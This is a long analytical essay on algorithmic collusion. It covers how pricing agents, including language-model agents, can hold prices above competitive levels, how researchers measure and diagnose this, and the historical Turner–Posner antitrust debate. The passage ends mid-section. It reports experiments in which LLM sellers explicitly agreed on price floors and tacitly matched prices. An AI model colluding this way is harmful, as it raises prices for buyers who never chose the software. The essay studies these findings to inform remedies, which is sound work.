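# When AI agents that each act rationally produce a harmful outcome together: whether to constrain the agents, their environment or the market

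## How agents that each serve their owner can together harm others

A pricing agent is a program that sets prices for a firm. When rival sellers each use one, prices can settle above the competitive level, even without any seller asking for this or the agents exchanging messages. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. It is the best-studied case of a wider problem in AI governance, where agents that each do what their owner wants can together harm other people. Anyone who wants to prevent this has to decide whether to constrain the agents, their environment or the market.

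Sellers have used pricing software for years. By 2015, over a third of the vendors in a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices, according to figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Businesses began using language models for pricing later. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among those that have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

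### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Much of the research on pricing agents uses one small market, which Calvano and colleagues set out and Fish and colleagues later adopted. Two firms sell rival products, and each unit costs 1 to make. In every round, both firms set their prices simultaneously, and each of, say, 100 potential buyers then buys one of the two products or neither.

Logit demand is the rule for how the buyers divide. Each buyer gives each option a score, which is its quality minus its price plus a personal taste that differs from buyer to buyer, and picks the option with the highest score. Because tastes vary, a seller who charges slightly more than its rival loses some customers and keeps the rest. If the two prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales and profit are

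q₁ = 100 × exp((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ ( exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) )

π₁ = (p₁ − c) × q₁

Here a = 2 is the quality of each product, c = 1 is the cost of a unit, and a₀ = 0 is the value of buying nothing. The differentiation parameter, μ = 0.25, measures how different the two products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero, the products become interchangeable, and a seller can take the whole market with the smallest price cut.

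Now compare two situations, one in which both sellers charge 1.47 and one in which both charge 1.93.

| Per round, 100 potential buyers | Both charge 1.47 | Both charge 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each seller | 22.3 | 33.7 |
| People who buy | 94 | 73 |
| Buyers' surplus | 71.5 | 32.7 |

Buyers' surplus is what the products are worth to the people who buy them, less what they pay. (In this market it equals 100μ times the natural logarithm of the divisor in the demand formula.) At the higher price, the sellers together gain 23 and the buyers lose 39. The difference of 16 is value lost from sales that no longer happen, because 21 people in the hundred have stopped buying.

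### Why neither seller cuts the price

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing only its own. If the sellers compete for only one round, the equilibrium is for both to charge 1.47. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives each seller's best price as c + μ/(1 − s), where s is the share of all potential buyers that it serves. At 1.47 each seller serves 47 percent, and the formula gives 1 + 0.25/0.53 = 1.47. This price is the competitive benchmark, and any price above it is supracompetitive. The benchmark is well above cost because each seller has customers who prefer its version.

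A single owner of both products would use a slightly different formula, c + μ/(1 − 2s). When one product's price rises, some of its customers switch to the other product and the owner still gets their money, so raising prices costs that owner less than it costs a seller with one product. This formula gives 1.93, the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit.

Two separate sellers cannot sustain a price of 1.93 in a game played once. If both intended to charge it, either could drop to 1.66 and earn 41.2 instead of 33.7, leaving the other with 20.1. Threats of retaliation do not help, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains, because players in a single round cannot carry them out.

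A repeated game gives them that chance. Suppose each seller charges 1.93 as long as the other does, and goes back to 1.47 for good if the other ever undercuts. Let δ be the value today of one unit of next round's profit. A seller that keeps to the high price earns 33.7 in every round, which is worth 33.7/(1 − δ) today. A seller that cheats earns 41.2 once and 22.3 in each round afterwards, which is worth 41.2 + δ × 22.3/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price is more profitable whenever δ is above about 0.4, the threshold that Calvano and colleagues also give. At their baseline δ of 0.95, keeping to the high price is worth about 675, compared with about 465 for cheating. Sellers whose software reprices several times a day have little reason to discount the next round's profit.

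So 1.93 is also a Nash equilibrium in the repeated game. The sellers don't have to meet or promise anything; each only has to expect that the other would respond to a price cut. Economists call this kind of high pricing tacit collusion. Patient sellers can sustain many of the prices between 1.47 and 1.93 in the same way, so knowing that the agents are rational is not enough to predict which price they will settle on. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that, for AI systems in general, one situation usually allows several equilibria, which can differ sharply in total welfare and in who receives it.

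To place an outcome between the two benchmarks, researchers use a collusion index:

index = (observed − competitive) ÷ (monopoly − competitive)

The index is 0 at the competitive benchmark and 1 at the monopoly outcome, though it can fall below 0 or, when calculated from prices, rise above 1. Garra calculates it from prices, while Calvano and colleagues use profits, so one has to check which version a figure comes from. If both sellers charge 1.70, the index is 0.50 on prices and 0.71 on profits, because profit rises quickly just above the competitive benchmark and levels off near the monopoly price. At 1.70, buyers lose 53 percent of what they would lose under monopoly, so in this market the price version is closer to the harm to buyers.

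### Aligned with whom?

Whether the agents in such a market are misaligned depends on whose aims count. An agent acts on behalf of its principal, here the selling firm. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

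In their example, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it makes users more politically polarised. The type of failure depends on Mark's reaction, since the software is the same either way. If he is dismayed, the system has failed to serve him, which is a failure of direct alignment. The failure is purely social if he learns of the polarisation and carries on, because the system has then done what he wanted. The same is true when a firm sees its agent hold the price at 1.93 and is content with the profits.

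Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, between "thin" alignment, which means faithfulness to the principal, and "thick" alignment, which also requires the system's conduct to be good. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) makes it by keeping one definition of alignment and varying the principal, who may be the company that runs the system or a person whom the system affects.

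The thin sense of "aligned" is more useful for choosing remedies. In this sense, an aligned agent does what its principal intends, within the law, and its effect on third parties remains an open question. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a reason to keep to this sense: if every bad outcome counts as proof of misalignment, the word explains all failures and no test could refute it. In practice, someone who sees buyers paying 1.93 and infers that the agents are defective will also search them for a fault that may not exist. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, attribute collusion among language-model agents to the agents' success at the goals they were given, which left out the wider public.

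The problem arises only because an agent can serve its owner well while harming others, and it lasts because owners are satisfied with such agents. Agents that weighed buyers' surplus equally with profit would charge 1, the cost of a unit, and no firm would install them because they would earn it nothing. If agents served their owners badly, say by pricing so high that both firms lost money, the owners would notice and replace them.

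Korinek and Balwit are cautious about whether developers should simply build to the thick standard, because societies agree on some rankings of outcomes but disagree on many others, and no general method turns individual preferences into a complete social ranking. They list the freedom to decide how to compete among the things an open society may leave to operators, provided the operators respect the rules. That seems right for prices, since few people want a software company to decide what a fair margin on shoes is. But much then depends on what the rules are.

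### Who would want it fixed

The two sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma, game theory's best-known example of individually sensible choices with a bad joint result. In a single round where the only prices are 1.47 and 1.93, each seller earns 33.7 if both charge 1.93 and 22.3 if both charge 1.47. If only one charges 1.47, that seller earns 36.8 and the other earns 11.8. Each seller therefore earns more at the low price whatever the other charges, so both choose it and earn less than if both had charged 1.93.

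For buyers, that is the good outcome. The sellers' failure to cooperate is competition, and buyers are harmed once the sellers escape their dilemma. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish conflict, in which AI agents with different goals fail to cooperate, from collusion, in which agents cooperate where other people need them to compete. The distinction also matters for research priorities. Hammond and colleagues want more work on AI systems that can cooperate for their principals' joint benefit, which is sound advice for preventing conflict but would, in a market like this one, help the sellers get to 1.93.

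It matters even more for politics. Players who hurt themselves have every reason to look for a remedy, such as a contract or a referee, and they will pay for it. Some groups of AI agents do hurt themselves and their own principals, for instance by exhausting a resource they share. In the pricing case, however, the players benefit. The deployer (the firm that uses the agent) earns more, and the vendor that sold it the pricing product has a satisfied customer. The harm falls on buyers, who are numerous, lose a little each, and never chose the software. They may not know that they are losing, because 1.93 looks like any other price.

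### What can change, and who can change it

It is possible to change the agents, their environment or the structure of the market. Changing the agents means changing their instructions, objectives or training. The environment is the rules, information and payoffs that the agents face, which someone can alter without changing the agents' code. Market structure is how many sellers there are, how easily others can enter, and how many independent suppliers of pricing agents the sellers use. Garra's interventions fall into the same categories: a warning added to the agents' instructions, a penalty deducted from their profits, and a third seller added to the market.

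No single party controls all of this.

| Party | Agents | Environment | Market structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training and built-in limits | Little | Whether one model serves most of a market |
| Vendor of the pricing product | Objective, default instructions | Which data on rivals the product takes in | How many competing sellers it supplies |
| Deployer | Its own agent's instructions and price limits | Little | Its choice of supplier |
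| Platform operator | Conditions for using agents on its site | Ranking of offers, fees, what sellers can see | Which sellers it admits |
| Court | Orders against particular firms | Damages and fines | Blocking a merger, ordering a sale |
| Legislature | Bans or duties for kinds of software | Size and trigger of penalties | Rules on entry and on shared suppliers |

The parties in the upper rows can act fastest but have the weakest motive to do so. A developer may also be unable to see the problem, because its model sets prices for competing firms in separate conversations, neither of which looks wrong. Platform operators have mixed motives, since a marketplace wants shoppers to come back but often earns a share of sales. *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, a University of Washington summary of research by three of its scholars, describes how a platform that puts revenue first can help sellers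 maintain high prices by keeping expensive products in view. The operator could instead use its control over what shoppers see to push prices down, if it chose to or a legislature required it. Courts and legislatures answer to a wider public, but they act slowly and need evidence that is mostly held by the firms.

Economists and lawyers faced this choice long before pricing agents existed. A few large firms that watch one another's prices can end up in the same position as the two sellers without any software. According to Quanta Magazine, American law has relied for more than a century on banning backroom deals. That ban doesn't settle what to do when there was no deal, and the antitrust scholars Donald Turner and Richard Posner gave opposing answers to that question in the 1960s. The tools under discussion for AI come largely from them and their successors. A companion to the paper by Pierucci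 and colleagues, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), reports that Idowu and colleagues reviewed the tools used on humans, including sanctions, rewards for whistleblowers, auditing and structural measures, and matched each to an intervention on AI agents.

The match is imperfect, mainly because the agents differ. Nobody can rewrite a sales director's understanding of what a price cut will provoke. Korinek and Balwit observe that a principal mostly has to use incentives to work around a human agent's existing drives, while the makers of an AI system choose its goals. Constraining the agent was close to hopeless as a policy for human oligopolists, but with software it is at least possible to try, and it is cheap, which explains much of its appeal.

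## Measuring the harm and finding what keeps it in place

Anyone choosing a remedy needs to know whether prices are above the competitive benchmark and, if they are, why no seller undercuts them. Researchers can easily tell whether prices are too high in a simulated market, because they wrote the demand formula and can calculate the benchmark, but this is hard in a real market. Finding the cause is hard in both, because several mechanisms can produce the same high price, and a remedy that removes one may leave the others in place.

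### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues put the two-seller market in the hands of Q-learning programs. Q-learning is a trial-and-error method that learns the long-run value of each action in each situation. Here an action is one of 15 prices, and a situation is the pair of prices that the sellers charged in the last round. That makes 225 situations and a table of 3,375 entries, each of them an estimate of what a price will earn, now and later, in a given situation. After every round the program revises one entry:

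new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the situation that follows)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ discounts future profit, as before. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks a price at random to learn about prices it would otherwise ignore, and it does this less often over time.

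The programs began with no knowledge of demand and could not exchange messages. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and normally stopped a session once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. Measured on profits, the collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 depending on the settings, and 0.85 for the settings they studied most closely. If both sellers charged the same price, a profit index of 0.85 would correspond to a price of about 1.77. Measured on prices, the index would then be 0.65, and buyers would lose about two-thirds of what they lose under monopoly.

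With middling settings, the programs took 850,000 rounds on average to settle on their prices, which would be 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Calvano and colleagues note that prices start to rise much earlier, but they treat the time scale as an open issue. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel are more critical in *Artificial Collusion*. They find that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on time scales too long to matter to the firm's objective.

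Not all learning programs behave like this. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of seven standard learning methods, including each method against itself, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. The Q-learning experiments are best read as proof that programs can arrive at high prices on their own, and as the most thorough study of how they do it, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens.

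### Sellers run by language models

A language model is already trained, so it does not need 850,000 rounds of practice. Fish and colleagues put agents built on GPT-4 in the same market. In each round, an agent saw the unit cost, up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. It then revised the notes and set a price. Each run lasted 300 rounds.

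The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made the firm's long-run profit the top priority. One, which I'll call the profit prompt, added that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability.

 

The other, the undercutting prompt, stated that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more, and encouraged risky or aggressive experiments. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

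Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average, which gives an index of 0.48 on prices and 0.55 on profits. Agents with the profit prompt charged more and earned close to monopoly profits. In some runs they charged more than the monopoly price, which hurts sellers as well as buyers. The agents knew how demand works. When Fish and colleagues asked whether pricing below the competitor typically sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20.

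The result held under random shifts in demand and a difference in quality between the products. It also appeared in auctions with two bidders, where competition should push bids up to the full value of the item. Average profit in the auctions was 11.5 percent of that value with one prompt wording and 0.6 percent with another. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The median price was 1.72 and the median profit 29.2, so the index was 0.55 on prices and 0.60 on profits.

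Results vary by model. Garra ran the experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, and 76 percent of the runs with the profit prompt ended above the competitive benchmark, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the benchmark. Bichler and colleagues found that the way a model is connected to the market can also determine the outcome. These experiments don't show that a market has high prices just because its sellers use language models, so someone has to measure its prices.

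An authority's conclusion about harm also depends on what it measures. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions that two pricing agents shared. Prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly, but the sellers' total profit did not change significantly. An authority would have raised an alarm if it tracked the steadiness of prices, but not if it tracked total profit. Total profit seems the better guide to harm here, since buyers gain little from prices that fluctuate around the same average.

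Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran a pricing game with more sellers, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each maximised its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". The researchers then removed all direct communication, and the agents "price-matched to the penny via a public listings board".

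In the version with a private channel, the agents form an ordinary cartel. The version without the channel is closer to the problem here, but matching prices alone are weak evidence of harm. Strong competition would also lead sellers with identical goods and costs to charge the same price, though that price would be near cost. The gap between the matched price and the wholesale price would be better evidence, but Anthropic reports the matching without the gap.

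### Prices in real markets

Outside a simulation, investigators do not know the demand formula or the firms' costs. Firms also typically do not disclose details of their pricing software, as Calvano and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore compare sellers with one another.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), cited by Fish and colleagues, studied German petrol stations. They could not observe which stations had adopted pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors, but not at stations without them. In areas with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

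The evidence is persuasive because stations without rivals did not gain. They should have gained too if the software had merely tracked demand better. This suggests weaker competition, but it doesn't show how the programs affected one another, and the software's adoption is only inferred.

More recent evidence is broader but less direct. According to Fish and colleagues, Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026) found that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could be because competition weakened, because the software is better at telling eager customers from reluctant ones, or because firms that were already doing well are more likely to buy it.

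*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) sets out a different approach for an authority with access to one seller's records. The audit tests whether the seller's prices were close to the most profitable it could have set, given what rivals charged. The shortfall, called regret, is how much more the seller could have earned by a specified alternative to the choices it made. A seller that charges 1.93 against a rival at 1.93 has high regret, because charging 1.66 would have earned it 41.2 a round instead of 33.7.

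The calculation needs the seller's cost, which the auditor may not know. Hartline and his co-authors therefore settle for "plausible" non-collusion: a seller passes if some cost and some belief about the market, both consistent with the data, would make its prices roughly the best available. In the two-seller market, for example, a price of 1.93 would be a competitive response to a rival at 1.93 if each unit cost 1.53 to make. A seller whose true cost is 1 would therefore pass at that price if the auditor couldn't rule out a cost of 1.53.

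### Retaliation

The standard explanation for a lasting high price is expected retaliation, which can sustain the monopoly price in the two-seller market if δ is above about 0.4. A general formula shows where that threshold comes from. Write πC for a seller's profit per round at the high price, πD for its profit in the round when it undercuts, and πN for its profit at the competitive benchmark. If one price cut ends the high prices for good, keeping to the high price pays when

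πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δ × πN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (πD − πC) ÷ (πD − πN)

The numerator is a cheater's immediate gain, and the denominator is the drop in its profit when punishment begins. With profits of 33.75 before cheating, 41.17 while cheating and 22.29 under punishment, the threshold is 7.42/18.88, or about 0.39.

The formula also shows that a more modest price is easier to sustain. If both sellers charge 1.70, undercutting gains so little that the threshold drops to about 0.17. Slow detection makes high prices harder to sustain. If a rival notices a price cut only after k rounds, the cheater earns high profits for k rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.39. But sellers with a δ of 0.95 can sustain the monopoly price even with a delay of 18 rounds, so hiding prices for a short time would do little to stop them.

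All this shows that retaliation could hold prices up, but not that it does. Calvano and colleagues tested whether it does by removing the conditions it depends on. When they lowered δ to 0.35, just under the threshold, the index on profits fell from over 0.80 to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that 0.16 could come from the spacing of the 15 allowed prices. Programs without memory, which cannot retaliate, also made only modest gains. So the Q-learning programs were able to price competitively, and did so when retaliation was impossible or too weak to deter price cuts.

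### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even when sellers neither punish price cuts nor miss profitable ones. Economists have tended to see retaliation and failure to optimise as the only explanations. If they were, a ban on programs that punish price cuts would leave high prices only among sellers who fail to optimise.

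Their simplest market has one buyer, who always buys from the cheaper seller, and two sellers with no costs. Prices run from just above 0 to 1, the monopoly price, and competition drives them almost to 0. One seller sets its prices with a no-regret program, which over many rounds earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. Such programs are a natural choice for a firm that cannot predict its competitors.

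Now suppose the rival draws its price at random between 0 and 1 in every round. It cannot threaten anyone, because it never reacts to what happens. If the learning seller charges p, it is the cheaper one with probability 1 − p, so it earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so a no-regret program will end up charging about 1/2 and earning 1/4. The random seller makes the sale in the half of the rounds when its price is below 1/2. Its average price in those rounds is 1/4, so it earns 1/8 per round. The buyer therefore pays 3/8 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

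The learning seller has no good way to undercut the random seller, which has no fixed price to beat. A lower price wins more often but brings in less each time. The random seller would gain nothing lasting by charging a steady low price, because the learning seller would learn to go lower too, leaving both with almost no profit. Ordinary learning therefore discourages price cuts as a threat would, though nobody has written a threat into either program.

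The random seller can do much better by choosing its odds carefully. Suppose the chance that it charges more than p is 1/(e × p), for every p between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. The learning seller then earns p × 1/(e × p) = 1/e at any of those prices, so it loses nothing by keeping its price near 1. When it does, the random seller is cheaper in about 63 percent of rounds, at an average price of about 0.58, and also earns about 1/e. The buyer pays 2/e, or 74 percent of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this figure by computer for markets with up to 200 possible prices. For the general case, they proved that prices stay at some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, but the fraction in the proof is small.

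Both sellers share in the gains. If the random seller earns c per round on average, it must have charged at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of the rounds. The learning seller could have charged c/2 throughout and made at least half of the sales in those rounds, for an average profit of at least c²/8 per round. Its program guarantees that it earns at least about that much.

With a stricter kind of program, called no-swap-regret, the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. In hindsight, the owner of such a program could not have earned noticeably more by replacing one price with another every time the program charged it. When this program faces the best random pricing, neither seller could earn noticeably more by switching to any other program. Prices are then near the monopoly level, even though neither seller is threatening the other. But if both sellers use no-swap-regret programs, prices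 fall to the competitive level. The harm therefore depends on the pair of programs, so approving one seller's software in isolation does not protect buyers.

In this deliberately simple model, the buyer purchases at any price up to 1. The results extend to logit demand only when customers are sensitive enough to price differences. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that firms would profit from such a pairing, which is some reason to expect it, but they have no data on whether firms have found it.

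### Learning that stops too early

Some programs charge too much because they never discover that a lower price would earn more. For example, two identical programs might choose between the earlier prices of 1.47 and 1.93 by recording only what each price has earned. If they happen to try the same price in the same rounds, each makes a profit of 22.3 at the low price and 33.7 at the high one, so both settle on 1.93. Either would have earned 36.8 by charging 1.47 while the other charged 1.93, but they never tried that combination.

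Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied this kind of accident. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' summary, two identical programs with no randomness try the same prices at the same time, so neither gets data on the benefit of undercutting the other. The programs need no information about a competitor for this to happen. INFORMS's *When AI is Used to Set Prices* (2021), the announcement of that research, stresses that pricing software does not always account for rivals' prices. In the tournament that Bichler and colleagues ran, the highest prices came from two copies of the UCB method, which picks its next price by formula instead of by chance.

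Poor exploration can have the same effect without such symmetry. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that operate batteries and found that they quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. They argue that imperfect exploration, rather than great sophistication, could be the cause. They also found that a regulator may be able to correct the outcome by requiring the programs to learn separately or by intervening while they learn.

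Researchers dispute whether this also explains the Q-learning results. A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so one unlucky trial of a low price can make it avoid that price for a long time. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that programming in the fact that demand falls as price rises can make a substantial difference, because it lets the program also update its estimates for prices it has not tried. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference comes from how programs explore. They argue that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, whereas Asker and his co-authors studied programs that explore mechanically. If so, both sides can be right about the programs they studied.

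High prices of this sort should be fragile, because a seller that installed a better program could undercut the other without being punished. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop software that grossly fails to optimise. That may take a while, however, because an owner earning 33.7 a round, instead of the 22.3 that competition would have brought, has no obvious reason to look for a fault.

### Telling the causes apart

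The most direct test is to force a price cut and watch what follows. Calvano and colleagues took pairs of pricing programs that had finished learning, made one charge less for a single round, and then let both resume their learned behavior. In pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it.

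A lower price in reply does not by itself prove punishment, because a competitive seller also cuts its price when a rival does. Calvano and colleagues have better evidence. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before the prices recovered. A system merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first. Across the different settings, the harshness of the reply and profits had a correlation of 0.76.

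If the forced cut is profitable, expected retaliation cannot be deterring a well-informed seller, and early stopping becomes the likelier cause. But the cut has to last long enough for the other program to learn from it, and a single round may be too short. In the arrangement without threats, the learning seller judges prices by their record over a long history, so one unusual round would hardly affect its choices. The cut would look profitable and unpunished, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the programs had learned badly. The test also requires a working copy of the software, which an outsider will rarely have.

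Ordinary price records are enough for a regression, a statistical estimate of how far a seller's price follows earlier prices. Fish and colleagues fitted

price now = constant + g × own last price + b × rival's last price

to the later rounds of their runs. With the profit prompt, b was 0.10 and g was 0.48. With the undercutting prompt, b was 0.02, barely distinguishable from zero, and g was 0.28. A positive b means that an agent lowers its price after its rival does, and a positive g means that the effect lingers. Fish and colleagues see in this a pattern consistent with reward and punishment, and a stronger one in the runs with higher prices.

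The punishment is mild, though. With the profit prompt, a one-off cut of ten cents by the rival would lower the agent's price by about one cent in the next round and by about two cents in total over all later rounds, since 0.10/(1 − 0.48) is about 0.2. At the monopoly price, a small cut raises a seller's profit for a round by about as much as an equal cut by its rival would reduce it. To make the cut unprofitable, the rival's price cuts in response must therefore add up to at least the size of the original cut, but here they add up to about a fifth of it. Perhaps the agents would respond far more harshly to a serious price cut than to the small movements in these data. If not, they keep prices high because they expect retaliation that their rivals would not carry out.

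Another of their experiments fits that second reading. When an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the undercutting prompt, the undercutter charged less and earned more than its rival. This is only suggestive, because the undercutter's earnings should be compared with what it would have earned by keeping its price up, not with what its rival earned.

Regressions can mislead in two well-known ways. Sellers whose costs rise and fall together will change their prices together even in a perfectly competitive market, so b can be positive when nobody is retaliating. And a threat that works never has to be carried out, so the records may contain no price cuts even in a market where retaliation is decisive.

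Researchers can rewrite a language-model agent's notes and run the same round again, which they could not do with a human sales director. Fish and colleagues found that 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their agents' plans mentioned a price war, and that 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They went back to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices were higher by 0.039 on average. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

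So the expectation of a price war affects what these agents charge, whether or not the rival would start one. The effect is modest, at under a tenth of the gap between the competitive benchmark and the monopoly price, but it comes from one sentence in one round. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which could have changed prices on its own. The sentences about undercutting help to rule this out, because they involved the same erasure but moved the price the other way. The method cannot test any reason for a high price that the agent does not put into words, and the agents rarely mentioned price wars explicitly.

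Another way to test for retaliation might be to make the agents less patient. Fish and colleagues told agents with a version of the undercutting prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price was 1.685, against 1.689 without the addition. This is only weak evidence against retaliation, because a seller can prefer early profit and still have a discount factor δ well above 0.39. The agents may also have misinterpreted the addition, since their plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as before.

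A careful investigator would combine these tests and also calculate each seller's regret. Regret appears both when a seller is holding back for fear of retaliation and when it has never tried a better price, so it helps to show that prices are too high but is weaker evidence of why. In the case without threats, only the records of the seller that prices at random show regret, which is a reason to audit every seller in the market. The remedies that could plausibly work depend on the cause.

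| What keeps the price high | Changing the agents | Changing the environment | Changing the market structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected retaliation | Limit how programs react to rivals' prices | Delay sellers' view of rivals' prices; make penalties outweigh the gain | Add sellers, so that undercutting wins more customers |
| A learning program paired with one that exploits it without threats | Require low regret of every seller's program; a ban on threats would not help | Tie penalties to the price charged, whatever the strategy | Admit an entrant that undercuts both |
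| Learning that stops too early | Require more exploration, or estimates for untried prices | Intervene while the programs are learning | Have sellers use different programs, so that they do not explore in step |

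## The dispute between Turner and Posner over oligopoly pricing

Managers in an oligopoly, a market with few sellers, can also keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, forbids agreements that restrain trade, but these managers may never have agreed on anything. In the 1960s Donald Turner, a law professor at Harvard, argued that courts could do nothing useful about their prices and that the only remedy was to change the structure of the market. Richard Posner replied that courts could punish such managers much as they punish a cartel. Both were writing about people, and some of their premises don't hold for software.

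### Turner's case against a remedy in court

Turner's argument in *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962) starts from the fact that a seller with few rivals has to consider how they will react. Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, quotes Turner's example. If one of three equal producers doubles its sales by cutting its price, each of the others loses half its sales and will certainly respond. If there are a hundred equal producers, each of the others loses only one ninety-ninth of its sales and may not react at all. Later, as head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, Turner wrote that a price cut by a major seller in a concentrated market "must immediately be matched", so cutting prices is unprofitable.

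Farrell notices a gap in the example, since many small reactions could add up to a large one, and supplies the missing arithmetic. Suppose that everything the price-cutter gains comes from its rivals. Each rival then cuts its own price and wins back a fraction R of the sales it lost, partly from the first seller and partly from the other rivals. With n equal sellers, the share of its gain that the first seller loses again is

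R ÷ (n − 1)

If rivals win back as much as they lost (R = 1), that share is about 1 percent with a hundred sellers, 50 percent with three, and 100 percent with two.

Turner argues that a seller that keeps its price up for this reason is, like any rational seller, charging the most profitable price in its circumstances. A wheat farmer does the same, but has thousands of competitors who will not notice what the farmer charges.

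Turner accepted that such pricing might fit the wording of Section 1 but thought no remedy was possible (Panner, 2018, *Sorting the Collusive Goats from the Consciously Parallel Sheep*). If a court ordered one of the two sellers in the earlier example to ignore its rival's reactions, the seller would have to choose a price as though the rival would not respond, while knowing that it would. The court could give a clearer order by setting the price itself, but it would then have to revise that price whenever costs or demand changed, which is a regulator's job.

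If firms are behaving normally in unusual circumstances, the law has to change the circumstances. Turner and the economist Carl Kaysen had already proposed in 1959 that courts should be able to break up firms with lasting market power. Ten years later, in *The Scope of Antitrust and Other Economic Regulatory Policies*, Turner argued that the law on monopolies shared by several firms could come "virtually in line" with the law on a single monopolist. In *Parallel Exclusion*, Hemphill and Wu (2013) complain that enforcers have misread him as opposing every case about parallel conduct. Turner was reluctant to bring cases over high prices, but he wanted cases against oligopolists that shut out new competitors.

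In 1968, a presidential task force under Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago's law school, proposed the boldest structural plan. Its draft Concentrated Industries Act would have had courts break up the leading firms in large markets where four or fewer firms held 70 percent of sales, until none held more than 12 percent. Lyndon Johnson received the plan shortly before leaving office, and within a year a second task force, under the economist George Stigler, recommended against such breakups. Senator Philip Hart introduced bills of his own in 1972, 1973 and 1975, but Congress passed none. The Federal Trade Commission began a case in 1972 to break up the largest makers of breakfast cereal and abandoned it in 1982. The government also relaxed its strict limits on mergers between competitors in the 1980s.

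Turner's argument against suing was much more influential. By 1996 courts had cited the 1962 article in 65 opinions, according to Lopatka's *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* (1996). American law therefore adopted this argument, which lets the high prices stand, but not the part of Turner's position that might have lowered them.

### Posner's reply

Posner answered Turner in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969). According to Panner's summary, he objected that high prices do not follow automatically from rational behaviour and that the problem of remedy is easier to solve than Turner believed.

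Posner relied on Stigler (1964) for his first point. Stigler treated collusion as something firms can fail at. To keep prices high, firms have to find out who is secretly cutting prices and make them stop. Until they do, the price-cutter profits. By writing "immediately", Turner assumes that there is no such delay.

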